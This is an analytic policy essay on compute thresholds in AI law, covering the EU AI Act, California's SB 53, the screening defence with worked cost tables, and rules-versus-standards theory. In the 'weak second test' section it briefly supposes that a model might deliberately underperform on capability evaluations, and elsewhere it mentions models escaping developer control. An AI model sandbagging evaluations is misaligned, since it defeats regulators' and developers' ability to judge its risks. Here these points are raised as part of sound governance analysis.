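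The government justified the 2002 increase by predicting that machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and by citing the power of clusters. GAO concluded that the increase was "not adequately justified", as IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reported. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed, Weighted TeraFlops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's case for the new threshold still did not fully address the requirements of a 1998 law.

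This history is evidence against the idea that nobody will update a number once it is in law. The executive branch could raise the limit by itself, manufacturers wanted it to, and it did so repeatedly. The auditors kept asking for a better analysis of the security consequences. The argument that buyers would soon find such machines elsewhere explains why a limit has become hard to enforce, but does not show that the machines have become harmless.

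An export limit that rivals can easily evade costs American companies sales and achieves little, so there is a good case for giving it up. AI thresholds differ because a reporting duty on developers still produces information when similar models exist elsewhere. They could well face the same pressure to rise, though, because companies just above a threshold have a strong interest in raising it, and it is hard to think of a company that would gain by lowering it.

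### The record so far

As of autumn 2026, neither of the two main training-compute thresholds had changed since lawmakers first set them. The American threshold had stayed the same for three years, while the largest known training run grew nearly 50-fold.

California's yearly review can't be judged yet, because its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, 15 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. If efficiency triples each year, reaching a given capability will by then take about a quarter of the compute it took when he signed. The Illinois agency doesn't start reporting until 2029, at least two and a half years after the governor signed the act. Epoch AI's range of 1.8 to 5.3 for the yearly gain implies that the compute needed will have fallen by a factor of between 4 and 65 over that time.

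The European Commission can change its threshold faster, through a delegated act, but by autumn 2026 it had not done so, even though outsiders could name 33 models above the threshold more than a year earlier. The Commission took only a few months to raise the lower threshold, the one for general-purpose models, by a factor of ten. But it did so before the rules applied, and in a document that neither Parliament nor the member states had to accept.

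The Commission may have hesitated because the two examples in Article 51(3) support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let smaller models do more, which is a reason to lower it. But more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because large runs become cheaper and more ordinary models cross the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would free Aramco from having to argue that its model is not a leading one. The presumption would also not apply to a model like V4-Pro if later training took it just over 10^25.

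## The defence that a threshold is a first screen

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the number is crude and goes out of date, but they argue that it only needs to identify which models to test. Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for this view in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, makes a much shorter one.

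The essay deals with dangers that models did not yet pose but might soon, such as giving an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. The most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so these dangers would probably appear first in models trained with more compute than any before. Companies should therefore test every model above a compute threshold, and the government should restrict a model only if the tests find something dangerous. If a whole generation of models passes, the threshold can rise before the next generation arrives. Testing every new model regardless of compute would take thousands of evaluations, mostly of models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and Transformer argues that the expense would put many start-ups out of business.

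The essay suggests, as an example, a line above GPT-4's training compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5. Based on OpenAI's earlier hundredfold increases, a regulator in 2024 might have expected GPT-5 to need about 2 × 10^27 operations and thought a line at 10^26 was low enough. But GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which was itself probably below 10^26, so the line would probably have missed the model it was meant to catch. Transformer noted that reasoning models might weaken the link between training compute and ability. It proposed counting other kinds of compute too, or also testing any model as capable as those above the line, though it called the second idea "a bit of a fudge".

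### Six features of training compute

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to a regulator and rate other possible measures on the same features. These are four of the measures they compare.

| Feature | Training compute | Tests of capability | Number of users | Estimates of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others | High |
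| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Difficulty of evading it | High | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can check it | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Correlation with developer's costs | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |

The ratings are a first attempt based on judgement. Compute scores highest or ties for highest on every feature except correlation with risk, the feature its critics care about most. Defenders of the threshold argue that a first test and a final test need different qualities. A first test has to be cheap enough to use on every model and available early enough to act on. For instance, if a company knows before training that its model will exceed the threshold, it can protect the weights against theft during training.

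Outsiders can sometimes check how much compute a training run used. Cloud companies, for example, already bill customers by the chip-hour. If a customer rents H100 chips for 10 million chip-hours, the total cannot exceed 7.2 × 10^25 operations, even at the chip's theoretical maximum of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. The cloud company could therefore confirm that the run stayed below 10^26 without seeing the model or its data. This does not work if the developer owns its data centres, and it works badly if the developer splits the run between several providers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions a proposal to also monitor runs below the threshold, so that regulators can spot this kind of splitting.

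Transformer argues that secret runs are very unlikely, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This is convincing for the largest American developers, but less so at the European threshold, which a company could reach in 2024 for $7 million to $14 million.

Regulators in other fields also start with a crude number. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments examine a contaminant more thoroughly only if it exceeds a certain concentration. European data-protection law requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data "on a large scale", and member states have chosen different figures for this, mostly based on how many people the data concerns. However, training compute is further removed from harm than either of these numbers,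 because a concentration measures the harmful substance itself and the number of people in a database indicates how many a leak could hurt.

### What the number should and should not decide

Heim and Koessler propose that a crude measure of risk should trigger duties that cost little and are easy to undo, and that better measures can justify heavier duties. On this view, a compute threshold should let the regulator see what is being built and make companies spend enough on understanding their models' risks. Some precautions, such as stronger security, can also start at the threshold if the developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler would not tie most AI rules, such as those on privacy and copyright, to compute at all.

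*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute a smaller role than either risk estimates or capability tests. Ideally, a regulator would say how much risk is acceptable and measure each model against that. American aviation takes a similar approach, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing safely and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But nobody can estimate the risks of AI models nearly that reliably. The paper therefore recommends using acceptable levels of risk to help determine which capabilities are too dangerous without extra safeguards, and basing decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. It recommends using compute only to select models for closer scrutiny and some precautions, not to decide whether a company may go ahead with something risky.

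This defence answers much of the evidence against compute as a measure of danger. Someone who uses compute only to choose models for testing can accept that equally capable models may differ 41-fold in training compute. The threshold's value as a screen depends on how many of the dangerous models exceed it.

### An example with 2,000 models

Suppose developers release 2,000 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 40 models, including nine of the 10 dangerous ones. Thoroughly testing a model costs $500,000, and we assume for now that the test always gives the right answer.

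The threshold catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models, or 90%. Of the 40 models it flags, 9 are dangerous, or 22.5%, so 31 companies are burdened over a harmless model. But only 0.5% of all the models are dangerous, so a flagged model is 45 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. Testing the 40 flagged models costs $20 million, and testing all 2,000 would cost $1 billion.

Testing every model would cost an extra $980 million and find one more dangerous model. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage the model might do and how likely the damage is. If the model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, about the level that California's law counts as catastrophic, the expected loss is $10 million, far less than the cost of the extra testing. If the damage is certain, the testing is just about worth paying for.

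Now suppose the threshold still flags 40 models but catches only five of the 10, perhaps because developers have learned to build capable models with less compute.

| | Line catches 9 of 10 | Line catches 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models caught | 90% | 50% |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Harmless models flagged | 31 | 35 |
| Dangerous models below the line | 1 in 1,960 | 5 in 1,960 |
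| Cost of testing the flagged models | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost per dangerous model found | $2.2 million | $4 million |
| Cost per dangerous model found by testing all the rest | $980 million | $196 million |

The threshold is still a sensible way to decide where to spend a testing budget. A flagged model is 49 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one, so finding a dangerous model costs about a fiftieth as much above the threshold as below it. But half of the dangerous models now reach the public untested. Defenders can therefore be right that compute shows regulators where to look first, even if critics are also right that it gives poor protection.

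The regulator might not notice the change. It would test 40 models as before and find five dangerous ones instead of nine, which could just as easily mean that models had become safer. To tell the difference, it would have to check models below the threshold, and random testing is a slow way to do that. Testing 100 of the 1,960 unflagged models would cost $50 million and have only about a 23% chance of including any of the five dangerous ones among them. The regulator would do better to follow up clues that cost little to collect, such as surprisingly good scores on public tests or reports from users.

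### When a coarse screen is justified

Crossing the threshold must cost companies little, because most of the models above it are harmless. The earlier example of Alder and Birch assumed that the full duties cost a company $2.5 million a year and the basic ones $150,000. If a different company owned each of the 31 harmless models, the full duties would cost those companies a total of $77.5 million a year for nothing, and the basic ones less than $5 million. Heim and Koessler would accept heavier duties if the threshold were high enough to affect only a few companies with plenty of money. A revenue test can also limit the duties to such companies.

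A better test must follow the first screen. If nobody examines the 40 models further, the threshold becomes the final decision, and the law treats the 31 harmless models the same as the nine dangerous ones.

The second test corrects the error when the threshold wrongly includes a model, but a model that the threshold wrongly excludes never reaches that test. The first-screen defence therefore doesn't cover wrongly excluded models, and there also has to be some other way to catch them.

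Finally, someone has to recalibrate the threshold as training methods change. Heim and Koessler wanted the Biden order's threshold reviewed at least every couple of months. Each recalibration involves deciding how much to spend on finding the dangerous models that are harder to catch. In the second version of the example, a lower threshold might flag 200 models and catch eight of the 10 dangerous ones. The additional tests would cost $80 million, or about $27 million for each extra dangerous model found.

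### How the laws compare

| Law or bill | Cost of crossing the line | Later test | Check on models below the line | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Low | Red-team results that companies reported | Only the lower threshold for biological models | By the Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | High | Evaluation and risk assessment; the developer may also rebut | Designation by the Commission | By the Commission, unused as of autumn 2026 |
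| SB 1047 (vetoed) | High | Developer's assessment before release | None | By a state agency, every year |
| SB 53 | Low; moderate for large developers | Large developers' own assessments | None | By the Legislature, after yearly advice |
| Anthropic's draft bill | High, but probably only for large companies | Evaluation by outsiders | None in published accounts | Very limited, according to Charlie Bullock |

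President Biden's order best fits the description of a filter. It did not require companies to test their models or protect the weights, only to report what they had done. Heim and Koessler expected this reporting requirement to push companies into doing both, so as not to look irresponsible. It is less clear what the government would have done with a worrying report. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, less than five months before President Trump revoked the order. No known model had crossed the general threshold by then, so there was no chance to see how well the order worked as a screen.

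The EU AI Act is harder to classify. It requires developers of models above 10^25 to notify the Commission and evaluate the model, as a first screen should. But they must also reduce systemic risks and secure the model, with the prospect of large fines. Heim and Koessler recognise that this might go further than they would like, but say the detailed codes of practice could make the required safeguards depend on the results of the evaluations. That would keep the Act close to a first screen, since a developer that found little risk would need few safeguards. They also value the right to rebut, because it lets a developer drop precautions if its model turns out to pose no systemic risk. However, the rebuttal is largely about how advanced the model is rather than how dangerous it is.

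The Act also fits poorly with the same paper's rule of thumb that, all else being equal, stricter duties should come with a higher threshold. Of the laws in force discussed here, the Act has the heaviest duties and the lowest general threshold. This was easier to defend in 2024, when 10^25 was at the lower edge of what Heim and Koessler called the frontier. They thought a threshold one step lower would be very cautious and the most likely to cover harmless models. GPT-6 Astra has since taken the largest known run to almost 10^27, so the European threshold is now at about that lower step relative to the frontier. The Act's great advantage over the other laws is still that the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

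SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm depended on an assessment of that particular model, as Koessler and colleagues would want. But the compute threshold, together with the cost of the run, triggered the safety protocol, the shutdown duty and the yearly audit without any assessment, so it was more than a filter. Those duties can still be reasonably defended, because a model cannot be tested before it exists and any precaution during training has to rest on a prediction. However, the final bill dropped an exemption from an earlier version, leaving no exemption for developers whose models proved harmless.

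SB 53 has the opposite weakness. Crossing the threshold brings only light duties, but a smaller developer's basic report gives the state no reason to look closer. A large developer's own risk assessments are a kind of second test, though the company both designs and grades it. Defenders who call 10^26 a first screen in California are right that the duties are light, but they should also say that no public body carries out the closer examination.

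Anthropic's draft federal bill separates testing from restriction more clearly than SB 1047 did. As CNA reports, outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend it. Crossing the compute threshold would never be enough to stop a release, so the threshold is only a filter for that purpose.

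Crossing the threshold would still create a lot of work, since the duties Baker Botts lists are much like those in Anthropic's June framework. But if the draft keeps the framework's size test, only companies that can afford the work would have to do it.

A larger problem is that hardly any evaluation result could lead to action, which makes a screen much less useful even if it leads to careful tests. A judge could halt a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If evaluators expected a cyberattack to cause $900 million in damage and injure nobody, the government could not use this power. Stanciuc reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

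The main duties are also heavy in the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which two House members released in June 2026. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that they would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed 10^26 training operations. Licensed auditors would check compliance and assess how the developers reduce risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the audits would occur every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

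The House draft's transparency and audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would force a decision about the threshold, which none of the state laws does. But it is a clumsy way to update the threshold, because a divided Congress might fail to agree on a new number and let the rules expire.

### Filters that become definitions

One objection to the screening defence is that legislators soon forget the number was provisional. The history of 10^26 supports this. Anderljung and colleagues offered the figure only as an example, and it now defines a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. In these states, a model still counts as a frontier model even if its developer proves it harmless, whereas a second medical test can clear a patient who screened positive.

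Training compute could also be used in areas of law where it was never meant to serve as a filter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts might treat it as one sign that harm was foreseeable when deciding whether a developer was negligent. Regulators might use it as a rough guide to national-security risk. The article says they should weigh it alongside other evidence, such as the model's capabilities and safeguards. But a large total would then count against a developer when better evidence about its particular model is supposed to take over. If a test has shown that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, knowing that its training took 2 × 10^26 operations adds almost no information about that danger.

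Defenders can reply that this is a drafting fault that a legislature could correct, and the right to rebut in the European Act shows one way to do it. Regular reviews would also help. The same article cites a survey of US federal agencies in which every agency said that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when they had a set interval. California's review, though only advisory, has a set interval of one year.

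### A weak second test

The defence depends on a better test being available, and in 2024 its own supporters doubted that the available tests were good enough. Heim and Koessler wrote that proving a model lacks a capability is particularly hard, and that small changes in the wording of a question can produce very different results. A company can choose tests that suit it, and a model might deliberately underperform. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons also requires rare expertise and involves information that governments want to keep secret, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

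Using these weaknesses as a reason to screen by compute first, and then leaving the important decisions to the same tests, is somewhat inconsistent. Screening partly answers this by leaving more money to test each model. A budget of $20 million allows $500,000 for each of 40 models but only $10,000 for each of 2,000, and a thorough examination is more likely to find something than a quick one. Testing has also improved since 2024. The British and American government institutes now test models for dangerous abilities themselves, including open models such as GLM-5.2.

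But a bigger budget does not remove the errors. Suppose the second test recognises only 80% of the dangerous models it examines. The share of all dangerous models that the whole system finds is the product of the two stages:

share found = share above the line × share recognised by the test

The system finds 72% (0.9 × 0.8) if the line catches 90%, but only 40% if the line catches half. If the test also gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models, about three of the 31 above the line would be restricted unnecessarily.

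A weak second test also makes the compute threshold matter more than its defenders intend. If a clean result is unreliable, a cautious regulator will hesitate to let the developer drop its precautions. The developer then keeps paying for security and repeated evaluations because its model was large, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. The remedy is to improve the tests, since changing the threshold would only change which models have this problem.

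### Models that nobody examines

The most serious objection is that a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Transformer accepts that testing every model would catch some of these, but considers the burden too great. That judgement is reasonable in the first version of the example, where one model in 1,960 is dangerous. It is harder to defend if five are, and nobody knows which version is closer to the truth.

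A threshold might have to be very low to cover dangerous specialised models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool that designs molecules for new medicines. When researchers had it look for the most toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents. The article warns that in some fields the compute needed may be so small that a threshold cannot restrict anything in practice. Designing a poison on a computer is far from making and using it, but no plausible threshold for general models would have brought MegaSyn to a regulator's attention.

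For models below the threshold, Heim and Koessler rely partly on other rules, including criminal law and liability, which should apply regardless of training compute. Those laws are mostly enforced after someone has caused harm or tried to. For early warning, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users. Counting users would identify a popular small model, but only after its release, and would miss a tool like MegaSyn that a few specialists can misuse.

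Another possibility is a lower threshold for models whose weights anyone can download. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports considering this because other people can train such models further and the developer cannot take them back. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V4-Pro. But a training run of that size cost at most about $1.4 million at 2024 prices, so the rule would also cover many small companies and some university laboratories. The lower threshold would be tolerable only if crossing it required little more than submitting a short report and letting a government institute run the first tests at the institute's expense.

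## Bright-line rules and flexible standards in legal theory

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a bright-line rule, because the legislature settles its content before anyone drives. If the law instead requires drivers to go at a reasonable speed, it sets a standard, and a court works out what that meant after an accident. A training-compute threshold is a rule. Legal scholars have compared rules and standards for decades, and their work helps to separate objections to the figure of 10^26 operations from objections that would apply to any number.

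### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Someone who calls a legal line arbitrary may mean that it could just as well have been set slightly higher or lower. Most countries let people vote at 18, though nobody's judgment suddenly improves at that age. A compute threshold is arbitrary in the same sense, because a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is no more dangerous than one trained with 9.9 × 10^25. Every numerical rule is arbitrary in this way, so a critic who accepts speed limits and voting ages has already accepted this kind of arbitrariness.

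A more serious complaint is that the law draws its line on the wrong variable. If a country let people vote once they were 160 centimetres tall, changing the height to 150 would not make the law more sensible. Hooker makes this kind of complaint in arguing that training compute is a poor proxy for risk, and answering it requires evidence about how compute relates to risk.

"Arbitrary" can also mean that nobody had a reason for choosing the line. A legislature might pick a good variable and a good value by luck, but if it can't say why it chose the value, nobody will know when to change it. The Center for Data Innovation's remark that the definitions have "no strong technical basis" is mostly this kind of complaint about the values 10^25 and 10^26.

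The choice of threshold needs more justification when the alternatives are far apart. Lowering the American threshold of 10^26 by 5% would be a much smaller change than the usual error in outside estimates of training compute. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, and on Epoch AI's list for mid-2025, 33 models were above the European threshold and two were above the American. A legislature can choose 10^26 over 9.5 × 10^25 because it is a rounder number, but it needs another reason to choose between 10^26 and 10^25.

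A compute threshold would have a natural place if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly at a particular amount of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a sudden improvement in arithmetic during OpenAI's development of GPT-3. Early models could barely add or multiply, but scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Other abilities appeared at other amounts, though, and the amount needed for a given ability also varied between models. So even if each dangerous ability had its own natural threshold, no single number would fit them all.

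### Holmes and the five-year mortgage

The best-known defence of legal lines that could have been drawn elsewhere comes from a U.S. Supreme Court tax case, *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents for every $100 of debt, but exempted debts that fell due within five years. Louisville Gas & Electric had issued $18.8 million of 30-year bonds, so it had to pay about $37,600. It sued to get the money back, arguing that the exemption denied it the equal protection of the laws.

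The company won by five votes to four. Justice Sutherland wrote for the majority that two loans might be identical except that one ran for 60 months and the other for 59, and only the longer one would be taxed. His main objection was to using a loan's length to decide whether it was taxed at all, rather than to the exact position of the line. He reasoned that length could justify a larger or smaller tax, because a longer loan has the benefit of being on the record for longer, but could not justify taxing one borrower and charging another nothing. That reasoning would have applied equally to an exemption at four years or six.

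Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He argued that the law has to distinguish night from day and childhood from maturity, so somebody has to fix the point where one becomes the other. That point looks arbitrary when seen alone. But if a line is necessary and there is no logical way to place it exactly, he wrote, a court should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

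Defenders of compute thresholds can use this argument against anyone who asks why the number is not slightly higher. It does not justify choosing compute as the variable, and Holmes had to defend Kentucky's choice of variable separately. He thought the state could reasonably tax large money-market transactions and spare small loans to needy people who had mortgaged their homes. The legislature used a loan term of five years to separate the two. The term was therefore a proxy, and Holmes accepted it while hinting at some doubt. If the law was right in most cases, he wrote, an occasional exception would not make it bad.

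Using compute as a proxy for danger is easier to justify than Kentucky's use of a loan's term as a proxy for its size. Kentucky could have taxed large loans directly, because the document that gave a loan's term also gave its size. A regulator has no document that states how dangerous a planned model will be. A proxy is easier to justify when the thing a law is meant to address is harder to observe.

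Justice Brandeis, in another dissent, listed numerical lines that the Court had already upheld. One state inspected only mines with six or more workers. Another required fire inspections only for hotels with 50 or more rooms. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, an heir who received $10,000 paid 3% and kept $9,700, while an heir who received $10,001 paid 4% on the whole sum and kept $9,600.96, so the extra dollar left the second heir about $99 worse off. Birch, the invented AI company, would face the same kind of jump if its revenue passed $500 million. Brandeis's list shows how much unevenness courts will tolerate, but not whether the legislature should have smoothed out the jump.

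American courts now treat economic classifications much more as Holmes did. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such a classification stands if anyone can conceive of a rational basis for it, and that legislators need not have stated their reasons. A developer would therefore have little hope of overturning California's 10^26 threshold by arguing that nobody explained the number. A federal agency that chose the same number would probably have to explain it, since courts can set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious" and usually expect an agency to give its reasons.

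### Why rules misfire

The philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even a good rule sometimes gives the wrong result. A restaurant might ban dogs because some annoy customers. The rule is over-inclusive because it also keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, which would annoy nobody. It is also under-inclusive because it doesn't cover a screaming child or a pet monkey. Any rule that replaces its purpose with a simpler description can have both problems.

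An owner who bans dogs because they annoy people could still let in every dog that seems harmless. But the owner would then be judging each dog by whether it was likely to annoy people, and the ban would no longer affect the decision. For Schauer, a rule guides decisions only if people follow it in at least some cases where breaking it would better serve its purpose. Showing that a compute threshold covers a harmless model or misses a dangerous one therefore shows only that the threshold is a rule. A critic also has to show that these errors do more damage than officials would do by judging each model separately.

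Officials also make mistakes, and Schauer valued rules partly because they limit the power of the person who applies them. Under a law that covered "dangerous models", a regulator could go easy on a company with friends in government or pursue one that had criticised it. Both would be harder under a law that set its threshold by the number of operations used in training.

In *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Kathleen Sullivan found that the two sides of this debate appeal to the same values. Supporters of rules call them fair because they treat like cases alike, while supporters of standards call standards fair because they take account of differences that a rule ignores. Both sides also claim efficiency, the first because people can plan around rules and the second because standards don't go out of date. This pattern fits AI law well. A developer with a harmless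 model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would call it unfair to ignore the evidence about that model, and a competitor with a similar model would call it unfair to exempt the first developer.

The values don't settle the choice between rules and standards, so it has to depend on the circumstances. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) recommends deciding field by field, after looking closely at how rules and case-by-case judgement each go wrong there. One of the two ways it suggests to soften rules is to let officials and citizens openly revise their hard edges. Europe's right to contest the presumption at 10^25 does some of this, but the American state laws have nothing similar.

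His other suggestion was to use rules that settle who is entitled to what and let people bargain privately over the outcome. A company with the right to emit a certain amount of pollution, for instance, might use that right or sell it. This approach would be hard to apply to catastrophic risks from AI. The people whom a cyberattack or an epidemic would harm don't know in advance that they will be harmed, so they cannot bargain with the developer.

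### Comparing the costs

Economists compare the costs of rules and standards. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treats the precision of a law as a matter of degree. Precise laws make outcomes easier to predict, which discourages bad conduct and leads to fewer and cheaper disputes. But they take effort to write, fit their purpose imperfectly and need replacing when conditions change. The best level of precision is the point at which making the law slightly more precise would do as much harm as good.

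Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, concentrated on when somebody has to work out what the law requires. With a rule, lawmakers do this work once and in advance. With a standard, everyone who wants to obey the law has to guess the answer, and a court or regulator has to work it out again in each case. A simple version of his comparison says that a rule is cheaper overall if

F_R + n × (c_R + e_R) < F_S + n × (c_S + e_S)

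F is the cost of writing the law, n is the number of times people apply it, c is the cost of each application, including legal advice, and e is the average cost of errors per application. The subscripts mark the rule and the standard. A rule usually has a higher F and a lower c than a standard, so it compares better as n grows. But if its extra errors cost more per application than its lower c saves, the rule is worse than the standard however large n becomes.

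Suppose a well-supported compute threshold costs $20 million to research and write, and a standard that covers "models capable of causing catastrophic harm" costs $2 million to write. Both figures are invented.

| | Compute threshold | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $20 million | $2 million |
| Applying it to one model | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Average cost of errors per model | $1.2 million | $600,000 |
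| Total for 10 models | $32.1 million | $18 million |
| Total for 47 models | $76.9 million | $77.2 million |
| Total for 235 models | $304 million | $378 million |

The standard costs less for up to 46 models. The last row uses Epoch AI's middle forecast for the number of models above 10^26 operations by 2030, and at that number the threshold is clearly cheaper. But this result is fragile. If better training methods raised the average cost of the threshold's errors from $1.2 million to $1.6 million, applying the threshold would cost $1.61 million per model, compared with $1.6 million for the standard, and the threshold would never become cheaper.

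When errors lead to catastrophes, the damage can outweigh every other consideration. If the threshold missed one model that caused $1 billion in damage, and the standard would have caught it, the loss would average about $4.3 million per model across 235 models, far more than anyone saves on lawyers and tests. If the standard would have missed the same model, the loss favours neither kind of law. So the comparison depends mainly on how many dangerous models officials would catch by judging each one, and nobody has good data on that.

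Kaplow expects rules to take a lot of work to write because lawmakers must research their content. The American threshold took little work, since lawmakers adopted a figure that had already appeared as an example in a policy paper. Skipping the research brings no overall gain if it leads to more harmful errors later, which is the practical reason to worry about a number chosen without reasons.

Kaplow also separates the question of whether lawmakers settle a law's content before or after people act from the question of how many factors the law includes. Critics of thresholds often conflate the two. A rule can be complicated and a standard can be simple, as these examples from AI law show.

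| | Few factors | Many factors |
|---|---|---|
| Content settled in advance | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Different thresholds for different kinds of training data, combined with tests of revenue and spending |
| Content settled case by case | A model that poses an "unreasonable risk" | A regulator's decision based on a model's size, data, test scores and number of users |

When a compute threshold covers a harmless model, the problem may be that the threshold is too simple, not that it is a rule. President Biden's order addressed one such problem by adding a second threshold for biological models, which is still a rule. But extra factors help only if lawmakers know in advance which ones matter, and each one gives developers something else to measure.

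Kaplow (1997) notes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that simple rules are also easier to evade. A developer that planned to use exactly 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose almost no capability. On the figures from Mertens and colleagues, using 1% less compute would lower a test score of 50% to about 49.9%. Cutting compute tenfold would lower it to about 31%, so a developer planning to train far above the threshold would have to sacrifice considerable capability to avoid it. Such evasion is mainly a problem near the threshold, where the models are similar anyway.

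Companies can avoid a numerical rule by staying just under the threshold, which is harder to do with a standard. But a company knows better than any regulator what a precaution would cost, so it can exaggerate the cost and argue that reasonable care does not require the precaution.

### Which consideration weighs more for frontier AI

Some features of frontier models count against governing them by a rule. There are few of them, they differ from one another, and methods change between generations. A legislature that fixes the details in advance does a lot of work for a handful of cases and will probably get some of them wrong. A regulator that has to examine only five or ten models a year can look at each one closely.

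The argument for a rule is that a developer needs to know whether the law applies before it trains a model. It has to choose its precautions before spending perhaps $140 million on a run, and by then it can already estimate how much compute the run will use. Under a standard, it would have to guess whether a regulator would later find that the law applied.

Suppose that taking the legal precautions from the start costs $3 million, while adding them afterwards and paying a penalty would cost $20 million. A company that cares only about money will take the precautions if it thinks the law is more than 15% likely to apply, because 15% of $20 million is $3 million. If it puts the chance at 10%, it will skip them. The people making this estimate want to start training, so they are likely to make it too low. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger when companies decide how much risk to accept,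 and they list preventing "motivated reasoning" among the reasons for setting a limit beforehand. They also warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A compute total is harder to understate, because someone else can often check it.

A rule creates the opposite problem below the threshold. A developer planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows the state laws will not apply, so it may skip the precautions even if it suspects the model will be dangerous.

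The number of cases also depends on the legal question. Every developer needs to know whether a law covers its model, including the thousands whose models are far from the frontier. With a threshold, those developers can tell in minutes, while under a standard many of them might need a lawyer. Only the few developers above the threshold need to know what the law requires of a frontier model. Kaplow's comparison therefore supports using a rule to decide which models a law covers and a standard to decide what their developers must do.

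For deciding which models the law covers, then, developers' need to know their duties in advance favours a fixed rule, and this outweighs the case for individual judgement that comes from there being so few frontier models. This holds under the conditions that also justify a coarse first screen, such as moderate duties and another way to reach dangerous models below the threshold. If the law's main effect is to forbid a release, a regulator or court should judge the particular model, even though that takes longer. By that point the model exists and can be tested, such decisions are rare, and a mistake in either direction is serious.

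*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, is the fullest application of this theory to frontier AI. It compares two ways the law could require safety measures of developers: broad principles, such as requiring AI systems to be safe and secure, and specific rules, such as prescribing how to test for dangerous capabilities. Specific rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having a regulator closely supervise how companies follow them, and quickly building up the regulator's staff and expertise. They say the requirements should probably become more specific over time.

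This advice rests on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also depends on competent officials supervising companies, which would otherwise decide for themselves what a broad principle means. California's SB 53 comes close to this, since large developers write their own safety frameworks and no public body has to approve them.

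Schuett and colleagues' argument for starting with principles does not carry over easily to deciding whom a law covers. A company under a vague safety duty still knows that it has to do something, but if the definition of who is covered is vague, it may not know even that. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accordingly suggests adding a compute threshold to policies that now refer only to "advanced systems" or "systems with dangerous capabilities". The EU's AI Act already uses both a rule and a standard. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a compute threshold, while its separate chapter on high-risk uses requires that the risk remaining after precautions be "judged to be acceptable", as Koessler and colleagues point out.

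### The $50 billion line for banks

American banking law has used a similar threshold, which Congress later raised. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Like training compute, total assets are easy to count and only roughly related to danger. Smaller banks complained that the threshold treated them like the largest Wall Street banks. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter requirements to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it saw a need.

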